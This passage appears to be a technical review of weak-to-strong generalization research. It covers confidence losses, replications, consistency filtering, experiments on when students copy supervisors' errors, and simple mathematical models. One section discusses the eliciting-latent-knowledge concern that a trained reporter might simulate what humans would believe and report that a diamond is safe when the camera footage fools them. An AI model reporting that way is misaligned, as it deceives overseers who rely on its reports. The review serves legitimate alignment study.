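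Burns and colleagues raise $\alpha$ steadily over the first 20% of training, from 0 to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. The student starts by training on the weak labels alone, so it can work out what the task is. With a maximum of 0.75, $\alpha$ passes 0.375 after 10% of training. After that, a weak label of 0.2 can't on its own change the student's "yes" to "no".

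The language students trained for two epochs, so the first 20% of training covers only 40% of the first pass through the data. The student therefore first sees most of the training questions after $\alpha$ has reached its maximum. This means the loss mainly protects the general rule the student has learned by then and, to a lesser extent, its earlier answers to particular questions. Early-learning regularization is similar, but its targets average a network's past predictions, while here the target changes as soon as the current prediction does.

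This protection applies whether the student is right or wrong. In the invented example from this report's first table, the early student answered 850 of 1,000 questions correctly and its supervisor answered 700 correctly. They disagreed on 250 questions, of which the student got 200 right and the supervisor got the other 50 right. With $\alpha$ above 0.5, the loss would favour the student's answer on all 250, preserving 200 corrections and 50 mistakes.

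With two possible answers, any difference in accuracy between the student and the supervisor comes from the questions on which they disagree, so the student is right on most of those questions if and only if it is more accurate overall. The loss is therefore likely to help if the student is already more accurate than its supervisor by the time $\alpha$ becomes large, and likely to hurt if it is less accurate.

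### OpenAI's results

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, GPT-4, the auxiliary confidence loss raised median PGR across the 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. Burns and colleagues had tuned their methods only on smaller models and eight of the datasets, so tuning on GPT-4 doesn't explain the result.

The loss also made students agree with their supervisors less often, mainly because they repeated fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. As a result, the advantage of ground-truth early stopping over stopping on weak labels fell from about 15 points of PGR to about 5 at large size gaps.

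All this fits late-error ordering, because protecting early predictions should help if the errors come later. But preventing the late decline can't explain the whole gain. The best checkpoint of a plain run was typically about 15 points better than the last, while the confidence loss added about 55 points for the pair of models with the widest gap. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is a median over many pairs. Still, the loss probably also improves what the student goes on to learn. As in self-training, the student's confident answers may help it settle similar questions where it is unsure. Burns and colleagues cite earlier work showing that self-training can reduce a supervisor's bias.

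For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than plain training. A small student is about as capable as its supervisor, so when the two disagree, the student is right only about half the time, and reinforcing its answers gains little. The loss also did not help on some datasets where larger models did worse even with true labels. When Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's answers trivially easy to copy, the loss helped very little.

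Fine-tuning with the confidence loss also generally beat prompting the student with a few weakly labelled examples.

### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI tested the loss with a Qwen1.5 0.5B supervisor and a Llama 3 8B student, keeping $\alpha$ at 0.5. It processed one example at a time, so it computed the threshold from the student's 32 most recent predictions. It scored models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen "yes" question above a randomly chosen "no" question.

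The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets. A one-sided paired t-test of whether the average improvement is above zero gave $p$ = .135. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences, gave $p$ = .079. Neither is below the usual .05 threshold.

The count alone, 16 improvements in 21 datasets, looks like stronger evidence, since a fair coin would come up heads at least that often only about 1.3% of the time. The two tests give weaker evidence because they account for the size of each difference, so some of the drops on the other five datasets must have been large compared with many of the gains. The datasets also aren't fully independent, since SciQ appears both with and without supporting text. The confidence loss may well help on most tasks of this kind, but its average benefit at this scale is uncertain.

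EleutherAI's explanation is that its models were too small. If GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters, and pretraining compute grows with the square of a model's size, then Llama 3 8B used roughly one sixty-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The researchers marked their two models' approximate positions on OpenAI's graph, and the positions fell in a region where the confidence loss had made little difference for OpenAI too. So the replication doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, but it can't confirm the large gains either. EleutherAI also suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything these students know about the tasks, which would leave little for any method to add.

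The other modifications that EleutherAI tried gave mostly negative results. One replaced the student's hard prediction with its actual probability, which turns the added term into a penalty on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the student is. The strength of the push towards the student's preferred answer, before multiplying by $\alpha$, then changes from $1-p$ to

$$p\,(1-p)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

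for an answer with probability $p$ above one half. At $p$ = 0.55 that is 0.05 instead of 0.45. The entropy penalty therefore does little for the questions where the student only leans towards an answer, which are the easiest for a wrong label to overturn. Burns and colleagues also found it less effective than the hard version when fine-tuning.

A second variant, the confidence window, trained the student only on questions where its confidence was still low, so training neither reinforced nor counteracted its confident predictions. This variant wasn't convincingly better than ordinary training.

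EleutherAI also used its probes to clean up the training data. One version dropped the examples where a probe's prediction differed most from the weak label, usually 10% of the data. Another replaced the weak labels with the probe's predictions. Both generally did worse than training on the original data. The probes were trained on the weak labels, so they may have learned some of the same errors.

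### When the student has little lead

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tested the loss on a larger student, Qwen-14B, with two supervisors. The datasets contain science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and questions about a story that require common sense (CosmosQA). All figures are accuracies measured against true labels, and the last column shows the paper's own method.

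| Supervisor and dataset | Supervisor | Plain student | With confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 68.6% |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 75.1% |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 90.6% |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 83.4% |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 81.3% | 83.9% |

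The loss helped most on SciQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, where the plain student was already 13 points ahead of the supervisor. On BoolQ with the same supervisor, the plain student was only one point ahead, and adding the loss took it below the supervisor, with PGR falling from about 4% to −11%. We would expect this if the student's disagreements with GPT-2 were about as likely to be wrong as right, and the loss reinforced them.

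BoolQ with the Qwen-1.8B supervisor is an exception to this pattern, because the loss helped even though the student's lead was only two points. However, the leads were measured at the end of training, and what matters is the student's lead while $\alpha$ is rising. The results also have no error bars, so a difference of about a point may be noise.

The selective method first trains the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly, using a separate set of science questions (ARC) with true labels. When the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

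This gave the best accuracy in all six settings. Predicting what the student knows matters most. Without it, PGR on CosmosQA with the Qwen-1.8B supervisor fell from 44.6% to 21.1%, the same as plain training. But part of the gain comes from the extra true labels. A student that trained on the ARC questions without using them to choose between labels reached 29.7%.

The prediction also has to work on tasks where nobody has true labels, and the evidence that it does is mixed. The paper reports how well a classifier trained only on ARC separated the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The classifier scored 89 on SciQ and about 80 on BoolQ and CosmosQA, but only 48 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The paper calls this decent generalization, which is fair for the easier tasks but not for GSM8K, where the student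 most needed the prediction and the classifier did no better than guessing.

### Reverse cross-entropy and other variants

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, give a theoretical reason to prefer confident students. They show that the student's error is at most the supervisor's error, minus a term for the mismatch between the two models, plus the entropy of the student's predictions and a remainder. All else being equal, a more confident student has lower entropy and so gets a better guarantee. But the remainder can grow with the student's error, so the theorem doesn't show that more confidence helps every student.

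Their experiments on two preference datasets, with six pairs of models on each, support this. On HH-RLHF, where students were right 66% to 71% of the time, the auxiliary confidence loss beat plain training for all six pairs, by up to 1.7 points. On CAI-Harmless, where accuracy was already above 92%, it helped only one pair and did up to 0.4 points worse than plain training on the others. Xu and colleagues add that the rise in $\alpha$ at the start of training needs careful tuning.

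They favour a different loss, reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the student's prediction and the weak label:

$$\text{RCE} = -\,p\,\ln y - (1-p)\,\ln(1-y)$$

Reverse cross-entropy pushes on the student's score with strength $p(1-p)$ times a constant that depends on the weak label. For a weak label of 0.2, the constant is about 1.4. If the student is undecided, at $p$ = 0.5, the loss pushes it towards "no" with a strength of 0.35, a little more than the 0.3 of ordinary cross-entropy. If the student is confident in "yes", at $p$ = 0.95, the push is only 0.07, compared with 0.75 for ordinary cross-entropy. So this loss also protects the student's confident answers, whether they are right or wrong, and it doesn't need a hard prediction, a threshold or a schedule.

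Xu and colleagues got their best results by combining reverse and ordinary cross-entropy. One version uses reverse cross-entropy where the supervisor is unsure and ordinary cross-entropy elsewhere, and another adds the two in fixed proportions. One of these versions came first, or tied for first, in all 12 comparisons. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* reports that the auxiliary confidence loss helped slightly, and helped more when built on reverse cross-entropy.

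The confidence loss can also help more when there are several supervisors. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), a single Pythia-1.4B supervisor gave a PGR of 42% on text classification, and the loss raised this to 51%. With three supervisors, their labels combined by a Bayesian method, the loss raised PGR from 60% to 76%. Better labels at the start should give the student a bigger lead by the time its own predictions take over, though the paper's results don't test that explanation.

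Other methods use confidence to select examples. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) trains the student on weak labels, then retrains it on the examples where it is most confident, using a loss that tolerates wrong labels better. This improved average accuracy, but the confident subset tends to leave out examples from minority groups, and a drop in accuracy on those groups may not show in the average. *Trust Functions* (2026) argues that judging labels by a model's outputs is unreliable, and instead uses internal activations to learn which weak labels to trust.

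### Filtering by consistency

Shi and colleagues deal with overfitting by changing the training data. The supervisor answers each mathematics problem ten times, and its confidence is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. They measure confidence this way because their students write out full solutions, which don't have a single yes-or-no probability.

In the first stage, the researchers keep only the problems on which the supervisor is confident and fine-tune the student on the supervisor's answers. In the second stage, this student answers the discarded problems several times, and the researchers keep those it answers consistently. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the strong model on both sets.

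The second stage exists because confident labels tend to belong to easy problems. As the researchers raised the required confidence, the average difficulty of the remaining problems dropped from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of problems about counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Accuracy improved at first but declined when the filter became too strict.

| Student and test | Plain training | First stage | Both stages | PGR, plain → both stages |
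|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 75.2% | 80.3% | 81.5% | 7% → 121% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 18.2% | 34.0% | 35.2% | 36% → 121% |
| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 62.4% | 71.1% | 72.9% | 51% → 90% |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 16.8% | 21.2% | 21.8% | 66% → 127% |

The PGR figures make some of these gains look bigger than they are. Judging by these figures, the supervisor and the ceiling were less than six points apart for Llama 3 on GSM8K, so a gain of 6.3 points in accuracy became 113 points of PGR. A PGR above 100% means that the student beat the model trained on true labels, so that model was evidently not a real ceiling. The best confidence threshold varied a lot between tasks, and Shi and colleagues leave open how to choose it automatically. A developer without true labels might not do as well.

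Burns and colleagues had less success with a similar filter on language tasks and chess. They kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were around 60% accurate, but not once their accuracy reached 70% to 80%. This pattern may partly explain the large gains on MATH, where the PGR figures imply that both supervisors solved only about 11% of the problems. It doesn't explain the gain for Llama 3 on GSM8K, where the supervisor solved about three quarters of the problems.

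Shi and colleagues also repeated the second stage on GSM8K without the consistency filter, so that the student trained on its own answers indiscriminately. They started from four versions of the first stage. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.2 points in three cases and stayed the same in the fourth. With the filter, it rose by 0.7 to 1.9 points in all four. This is fairly direct evidence that students can reinforce their own mistakes. It also suggests that consistency separates good answers from bad ones well enough to be useful, at least on school mathematics.

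### Unbalanced classes and free-form answers

The median threshold works badly when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose only 10% of the correct answers are "yes". A batch of 32 questions then has about three whose correct answer is "yes", but the threshold still marks 16 as "yes", so about 13 of the hard predictions are wrong. Even if the weak label on one of those 13 questions is a correct and confident 0.1, the target at $\alpha$ = 0.5 is 0.55, and the loss trains the student towards the wrong answer.

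Rounding at 0.5 has the opposite problem. A student can be right 90% of the time by always answering "no", and a loss that rewards confidence can push it further toward doing so. Burns and colleagues report negative results with confidence losses when the data was very unbalanced and when they left out the balancing step. They suggest estimating the proportion of each answer from the weak labels. That should work if the supervisor's mistakes cancel out, but if the supervisor labels too many examples "yes", the threshold would be biased too.

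Free-form writing is harder still, because a language model chooses each word from a vocabulary of many thousands, and nobody knows in advance what share of the answers should contain a given word. Burns and colleagues say their balancing step is practical only when there are few classes. Their best results on chess, where the student writes out a move, came from training a chain of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before. *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2025) applies the confidence loss to video, but its student compares pairs of videos instead of writing text.

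One alternative that might suit generation multiplies the student's and the supervisor's probabilities for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a weak label of 0.2 and a student at 0.7, the target for "yes" is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 0.37$$

so the more confident of the two models determines which side of 0.5 the target falls on. This version needs no threshold. In early experiments by Burns and colleagues it beat plain training on two language tasks, but did worse than their main loss. In the tests on Qwen-14B it did about as well as the main loss overall, and it had the same failure on BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, where PGR fell to −16%.

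*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) tried something similar on written answers. Its student, GPT-4o-mini, was available only through a commercial service, so the researchers couldn't change the loss. They instead gave the student two answers to every training question, one from the supervisor and one of its own. The student became more accurate but picked up less of the style the supervisor was supposed to teach. Training a student to keep its own answers makes sense when it already knows what the trainers want, but it interferes with learning anything new from the supervisor.

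## Changing the kind of error while holding its rate fixed

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues report experiments that kept the share of wrong labels fixed and changed only which labels were wrong. Students learned some kinds of error much sooner than others, and often did not learn random errors at all. If students learn their supervisors' errors late because they already know the task, they should be slow to learn wrong labels of any kind.

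### Six sets of labels

For each dataset, the researchers flipped just enough of the true labels to match a real weak model's error rate. This gave them five artificial label sets to compare with the weak model's own labels.

| Label set | Questions with wrong labels | What could predict the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | Those the small model gets wrong | The small model's limitations |
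| Random | A random selection | Nothing |
| Longest prompts | Those with the most characters | Length |
| Shortest prompts | Those with the fewest characters | Length |
| Least confident | Those on which the strong ceiling model is least sure | The student's own uncertainty |
| Confidently correct | Those the ceiling model gets right with most confidence | The student's own certainty |

All six sets are equally accurate, but PGR varied widely between them. On three datasets, the researchers also tracked how often the student agreed with the labels during training. Agreement above the labels' accuracy means the student is copying errors.

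With the real weak model's labels, students often generalized for a while and then learned the errors. The auxiliary confidence loss reduced this later imitation. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, students imitated them much sooner. When labels were flipped at random, generalization often improved throughout training because the students learned from the correct labels without ever modelling the wrong ones.

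The student learned the errors at different times depending on which labels the researchers flipped, even though its knowledge of the task was the same in each case. That knowledge therefore doesn't by itself determine when a student learns the errors.

Knowing the task well may help a student imitate the length errors. Each wrong label is the opposite of the true answer, and the length of a prompt presumably reveals little about whether the answer is yes or no. To predict these labels on new questions, a student has to work out the true answer and then reverse it if the prompt is long. By contrast, if a supervisor answers "yes" whenever the wording of a passage and a question overlaps, a student could copy its mistakes without knowing any of the right answers.

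The two label sets based on the ceiling model's confidence could help test the latent-knowledge explanation. Every wrong label contradicts the ceiling model's answer where the model is confidently correct, but only about half do where it is nearly undecided, because there it is right only about half the time (if its confidence is accurate). If prior answers determine the order of learning, students should take much longer to fit the wrong labels that contradict a confident answer. The comparison is imperfect because the ceiling model has trained on true labels, so its confidence may differ from the student's before training. A student could also learn to reverse its answer whenever it is very confident, which is about as simple a rule as the one for long prompts.

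### Why simple errors need fewer examples

We can turn EleutherAI's Bayesian reading of latent knowledge into a small calculation. Suppose a student could learn one of two rules. The first gives the true answer and treats 30% of the labels as unexplained mistakes. The second reproduces every label, including the mistakes. The student's prior makes the second rule $2^K$ times less likely than the first. The more easily the student can express the supervisor's mistakes in terms of what it already represents, the smaller $K$ is.

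On average, each label favours the copying rule by

$$H(0.3) = -0.3\log_2 0.3 - 0.7\log_2 0.7 \approx 0.88 \text{ bits}$$

so the copying rule becomes the more likely one after about $K/0.88$ examples. The values of $K$ in this table are invented.

| Errors | $K$ | Examples before copying becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| On long prompts | 20 bits | 23 |
| A small model's mistakes | 10,000 bits | About 11,300 |
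| Random flips | 0.88 bits for every label | Never |

When the supervisor's errors fall on long prompts, the student soon copies them and benefits little from knowing the truth. When the errors are the small model's mistakes, the student gives true answers for thousands of examples before the evidence for copying outweighs its prior. Random flips follow no rule, so the student can reproduce them only by listing them, and the list grows as fast as the evidence for it.

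The calculation assumes an exact Bayesian learner choosing between two rules, which is a simplification of a real neural network. A real student might learn one crude habit of its supervisor from a few dozen examples and subtler ones over thousands, so its imitation of errors would rise gradually. Still, the calculation gives the same ranking as OpenAI's experiments and shows why the same student can learn some errors early and others late.

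### A student that can reproduce its supervisor

Burns and colleagues also built supervisors whose mistakes the student could reproduce exactly. They ran science questions from SciQ through a mid-sized model of the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal activations, a long list of numbers (features) for each question. The weak supervisor was a linear classifier trained on 10,000 questions using only the first $k$ features. The student was a linear classifier trained on the supervisor's hard labels for another 13,000 questions using all the features. It could copy the supervisor perfectly by giving the extra features a weight of zero.

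These students did little better than their supervisors. On test questions, they agreed with their supervisors far more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned the supervisors' errors. Agreement fell short of 100%, which the researchers attribute to limited data and a light penalty on large weights. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' labels with randomly flipped labels of the same accuracy, the students became much more accurate than the labels.

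The experiment compares finished classifiers, so it doesn't show the order of learning. But it does rule out the explanation that students surpass their supervisors simply because they have greater capacity. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier theories by what gives the student its advantage: greater capacity, different regularization or early stopping. The student here had greater capacity, since it used features that its supervisor lacked, but it still gained little.

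A short derivation shows why the two kinds of error have such different effects. Write the weak labels as the truth plus an error vector $\varepsilon$, with one entry for each example. Suppose that the student can represent the truth and fits the labels by least squares. Its remaining error on those examples is

$$\text{student error} = P\varepsilon, \qquad \|P\varepsilon\|^2 \le \|\varepsilon\|^2$$

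where $P$ keeps the part of the error that the student's features can reproduce and removes the rest. If the student can reproduce the supervisor exactly, $P\varepsilon = \varepsilon$ and it inherits every error in full. If the errors are independent random noise, a student with $d$ adjustable weights and $n$ examples keeps on average only a share $d/n$ of their squared size. With 1,300 weights and 13,000 labels, that would be a tenth. (OpenAI's students were classifiers with yes-or-no labels, so this describes them only roughly.)

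*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) develops this idea for students that learn from several supervisors. Only the part of the supervisors' errors that gets through the filter matters for such a student, so the most accurate supervisor isn't necessarily the best. *From Linear to Nonlinear* reviews related work on regression, which found that a student's gain over its supervisor correlates with how badly the student fits the weak labels.

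In a third version of the experiment, Burns and colleagues combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from the supervisor with 300 features. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips. It had averaged out the random flips but learned the supervisor's own mistakes.

This result makes PGR harder to interpret. Suppose the original supervisor is 80% accurate and someone flips 10% of its labels, which leaves 74% of them correct. If the ceiling is 90%, a student that copies the original supervisor perfectly will score 80% and have a PGR of 0.38 relative to the noisy labels. It will seem to have surpassed its supervision, although it has corrected none of the original supervisor's systematic errors.

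It also suggests that adding noise is a poor defence against imitation. When the researchers tried this in fine-tuning language models, students became worse at reproducing the weak labels, especially early in training, but their final performance didn't improve. Similarly, in the Bayesian example, if 10% of the weak labels are flipped at random, each label favours the copying rule by 0.46 bits instead of 0.88. The student then needs nearly twice as many examples before copying becomes more likely, but it still learns to copy.

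### Writing the weak label into the prompt

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the weak supervisor's prediction to every prompt, as either "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" A student could then match the supervisor perfectly by repeating one word. The table gives the average PGR.

| Training | Original tasks | Weak label in the prompt |
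|---|---|---|
| Plain | About 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| With the auxiliary confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

With plain training, students gained essentially nothing over their supervisors. They began with the same pretrained knowledge that had helped them on the original tasks, but it no longer protected them once copying their supervisors became trivial.

The confidence loss did slightly better on average, though the uncertainty is more than twice the size of the average. It also produced some real generalization on several tasks. The schedule probably explains much of the failure, because the student trains mostly on the weak labels at first. If the student learns to repeat those labels during that time, it has no independent answers left for the loss to preserve, and the loss then makes it more confident in the copied ones. Starting with the loss at full strength might help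 if the student already gives sensible answers without training, but it would also reinforce the student's initial errors.

In practice a supervisor's label doesn't come with the question, so a student has to predict it. The experiment therefore shows what happens when imitation is as easy as possible. Prompt length is an intermediate case, because the student has to learn the rule but can do so quickly.

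### Whether human errors would be easy to copy

What this implies for people supervising AI systems depends on how easily a strong model can predict human mistakes.

The concern that a strong student could very easily learn its supervisor's errors is older than the weak-to-strong experiments. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief might tamper with the camera, so the developers also want the system to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train a component called the reporter on cases that people can judge, and hope it will also answer honestly in cases that people can't.

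Two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator reports what the system has worked out. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that, so it will report that the diamond is safe whenever the video would fool a person. Both reporters fit the human labels equally well if the labels are all correct, but if there are any mistakes, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces them.

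Christiano and colleagues suggest that simulation might be easy for a model because a system that predicts the world already needs a good model of human behaviour, which the reporter could reuse. In the Bayesian example, that would make $K$ small and late-error ordering brief.

The other reason, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on late-error ordering, is that translating the system's knowledge into human terms could be harder than simulating a person. They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The AI system tracks individual cells, while the people in this world see only objects that move and collide. The direct translator has to store the complete cell pattern behind every object, but the human simulator needs only the rules by which people expect objects to behave. If the patterns are large enough, the direct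 translator may be the more complicated of the two. $K$ would then be negative, so the student would favour the human answer from the start, and early stopping would have no early period of accuracy to preserve.

The experiments with weak models seem to show the opposite. OpenAI's larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. If that trend holds, more capable models should copy even fewer.

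But Burns and colleagues doubt that it will hold for human supervisors, because a model trained on human writing may already be good at predicting human mistakes. They also tried stronger weight penalties, dropout and other ways of restricting what the student learns, and found no significant improvement. They suggest such methods may matter more when the student can fit the weak labels well.

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue posted on an internet forum, sets out the disagreement more generally. Doomimir, the pessimist, argues that people who approve whatever looks good to them will make mistakes, and that training will therefore favour an AI that models the approval process. Simplicia, the optimist, finds this plausible in theory but asks how it fits with evidence that networks tolerate bad labels. Image classifiers can learn to recognise handwritten digits even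 with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label remains slightly more common than any wrong one.

That proviso holds when the noisy labels are spread evenly, as in the digit experiments of Baygorrea and Gomes. It fails when people make a systematic mistake, because the most common label on the affected questions is then the wrong one. The digit experiments are therefore reassuring only about mistakes that remain a minority among similar questions. The pessimistic argument concerns errors that a short rule can describe, such as approving any answer that sounds confident. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* notes that supervisors in practice often have biases tied to demographic factors or to how the data were collected. These biases may be just as easy to describe.

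Pessimists can also find support in OpenAI's own graphs. A rough reading puts the weak supervisor at about 60% accuracy on the language tasks. A mid-sized student agrees with it on about 90% of the questions it gets right and 70% of those it gets wrong. The student is then wrong on

$$0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.34$$

or 34% of all questions, and 28 of those 34 points come from questions that the supervisor also got wrong. This might suggest that imitation is already the main thing holding the student back.

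However, many of those questions are hard. If a ceiling model of the same size would also have gotten 45% of the supervisor's errors wrong (an invented figure), difficulty would account for 18 of the 28 points and imitation for only 10. Without the ceiling model's answers to the same questions, the graphs can't show how much of the error comes from copying, or whether larger students really are worse at copying.

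The effect of model size depends on whether solving the task or predicting the supervisor's mistakes improves faster as models grow. Larger students will have a longer useful period before imitation begins if task ability improves faster, and a shorter one if error prediction does. In that case, larger students with a well-chosen stopping point might still never do worse than smaller ones, but they would have to stop earlier and earlier, and their accuracy could level off.

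In news-text experiments by Merdjanovska and colleagues, models fitted real annotators' errors sooner than simulated ones. This suggests that human errors are easier to learn than random ones, although some of the fitting may have been memorization. But the experiments didn't include a small model's errors at the same rate, so they can't show whether human errors are easier to learn than the small-model errors OpenAI studied.

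A more direct test would add a seventh set of labels, with real human mistakes, to OpenAI's six. Burns and colleagues propose a similar test, in which children at third-grade level, aged eight or nine, supervise the strongest models. For a fair comparison, the experimenter would choose questions on which the children and a small model have the same error rate, then train the same student on each set of labels and record how often it agrees with the wrong ones throughout training. If the student copied the children's mistakes much sooner than the small model's, the results from weak models would overstate how well human supervision works.

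Such a test might also show whether using several supervisors helps. Christiano and colleagues recommend collecting labels from different people who might make different mistakes, along with a small amount of very careful data. When people make different mistakes, their errors look more like random noise, which students can average out. But mistakes that nearly everyone makes would remain no matter how many people label the data.

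## Two mathematical models of early generalization and late imitation

OpenAI's students learned errors on long prompts quickly and a small model's errors slowly. Nobody can derive that timing for a large language model, but researchers have come close for much simpler students. Two of these models, both of students without pretraining, reproduce the rise and fall in accuracy. In one, a classifier learns to use evidence that its supervisor can't use, then loses that ability. In the other, a network learns different parts of its supervisor's answer at different fixed speeds, and the errors are among the slow parts.

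### Evidence the supervisor cannot use

In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun reduce an image to three patches. Two contain signals that depend on the image's class, and the third contains random noise. Each of the two classes has an easy signal and a hard signal. The easy signal always looks the same, while the hard signal is $+\nu$ half the time and $-\nu$ the other half. The researchers compare the two kinds of signal to a dog's face and its tail.

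The images come in three types:

- easy-only images contain two easy signals;
- both-signal images contain one easy signal and one hard signal;
- hard-only images contain two hard signals, whose signs may differ.

The supervisor is a linear network that scores every patch with the same weights and adds up the scores. If $+\nu$ counts as evidence for a class, $-\nu$ therefore counts equally against it, so the supervisor gets only half of the hard-only images right, whatever its weights. The student has a layer of filters that pass on positive scores and replace negative ones with zero (ReLU units). One filter can respond to $+\nu$ and another to $-\nu$, and both can count as evidence for the same class. Two filters per class are enough for perfect accuracy.

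The student never sees a true label, so it has to learn the hard signals from the supervisor's answers. It can do this with the both-signal images, because the supervisor recognizes the face and labels the image correctly, so the student sees a tail with the right label. On hard-only images, the supervisor is right about half the time, so its correct and incorrect labels roughly cancel out.

In the researchers' simulations, 40% of the images were easy-only, 30% were hard-only and 30% had both signals. In every 100 images, the both-signal images contain 30 hard signals, nearly all with the right label. The hard-only images contain another 60, about half with the wrong label. In total, about 60 hard signals have the right label and 30 have the wrong one. At the start of training, every signal pulls on the student's weights with a strength of about ½, so the net pull towards the truth is about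 (60 − 30) × ½ = 15.

### An early peak, proved, and a later decline, observed

The main theorem concerns a student with plenty of weakly labelled images. With high probability, there is a moment early in training when the student predicts the true class of every training image, including all those that the supervisor mislabelled. At that moment its error on new images is at most

$$(p_e+p_b)\exp\left(-\frac{n\,(2p_e+p_b)^2\|\mu\|^4}{C\sigma^4 d}\right)+p_h\exp\left(-\frac{n\,p_b^2\|\nu\|^4}{C\sigma^4 d}\right)$$

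Here $n$ is the number of training images, and $p_e$, $p_b$ and $p_h$ are the shares of easy-only, both-signal and hard-only images. The lengths $\|\mu\|$ and $\|\nu\|$ measure the strength of the easy and hard signals, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $d$ is the number of dimensions in each patch, and $C$ is a constant. Both terms shrink exponentially as $n$ grows. If there were no both-signal images, the second exponent would be zero, and the bound would give no guarantee for hard-only images.

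"Plenty" means that $n$ is large compared with $\sigma^2 d/(p_b\|\nu\|^2)$. The student then learns the signals, which recur across images, before it can memorize the noise, which differs in each image. The theorem also assumes that both-signal images far outnumber hard-only ones. The early peak still appeared in simulations with equal numbers of each, so this assumption may be stricter than necessary.

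The theorem doesn't cover the later decline, which the researchers observed in simulations and explain only informally. As under random label noise, the loss derivatives become unequal once the student confidently predicts the true labels. Correctly labelled images then have little effect on the weights, while mislabelled ones have a large effect.

A small calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose the student gives the true class a probability of $q_b$ on both-signal images and $q_h$ on hard-only ones. Per 100 images, the net pull on the hard signal is

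$$30(1-q_b)+30(1-q_h)-30\,q_h$$

The three terms come from both-signal images, correctly labelled hard-only images, and mislabelled hard-only images. When both probabilities are 0.5, the total is 15, as before. When $q_b$ is 0.95 and $q_h$ is 0.8, the total is 1.5 + 6 − 24 = −16.5, so the student starts to unlearn the hard signal.

The pulls balance when $q_h = 1 - q_b/2$, which is 0.525 if $q_b$ is 0.95. At that point the student does barely better than guessing on hard-only images, and the noise patch can easily change its answer. The student learned the hard signal from the both-signal images, but it now classifies those images by their easy signals, so their pull is almost zero and can't prevent this.

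This decline may not be error imitation, though. A student that has lost the hard signal could be guessing on hard-only images, or it could be copying the supervisor, whose answers there depend mostly on the noise patch. It can copy them exactly because two opposite filters, one for each class, add up to a linear network. Either way, it would get half of the hard-only images right and match the supervisor's 85% accuracy. Measuring agreement on new images would distinguish the two, since a student that copied perfectly would agree with the supervisor 100% of the time and one that guessed would agree about 85% of the time. The paper reports accuracy on new images but not agreement.

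### More data, worse final student

The researchers trained the supervisor on 5,000 correctly labelled images, with patches of 2,000 dimensions. It reached an accuracy of 0.851, almost exactly that of a model that misclassifies half of the hard-only images and no others. They then trained students on three amounts of weakly labelled data.

| Weakly labelled images | Epochs | During training | By the end |
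|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2,000 | Training accuracy rises faster than test accuracy | Fits every weak label; test accuracy close to the supervisor's |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | Training accuracy rises faster than test accuracy | Test accuracy above the supervisor's |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | Test accuracy rises faster and becomes nearly perfect | Test accuracy has fallen while training accuracy has risen |

Only the largest run shows early generalization followed by a decline. Training accuracy here means agreement with the weak labels. At the run's peak, the student's training accuracy was still about equal to the supervisor's accuracy, as the theorem predicts, because a student that knows the truth disagrees with the 15% of labels that are wrong.

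The smaller runs show two kinds of overfitting. With 75 images, the student memorizes noise to fit its labels and never properly learns the hard signal, so the overfitting is harmful. With 2,000 images, it still memorizes noise to fit wrong labels, but the overfitting is benign because the student also learns the hard signal and surpasses its supervisor.

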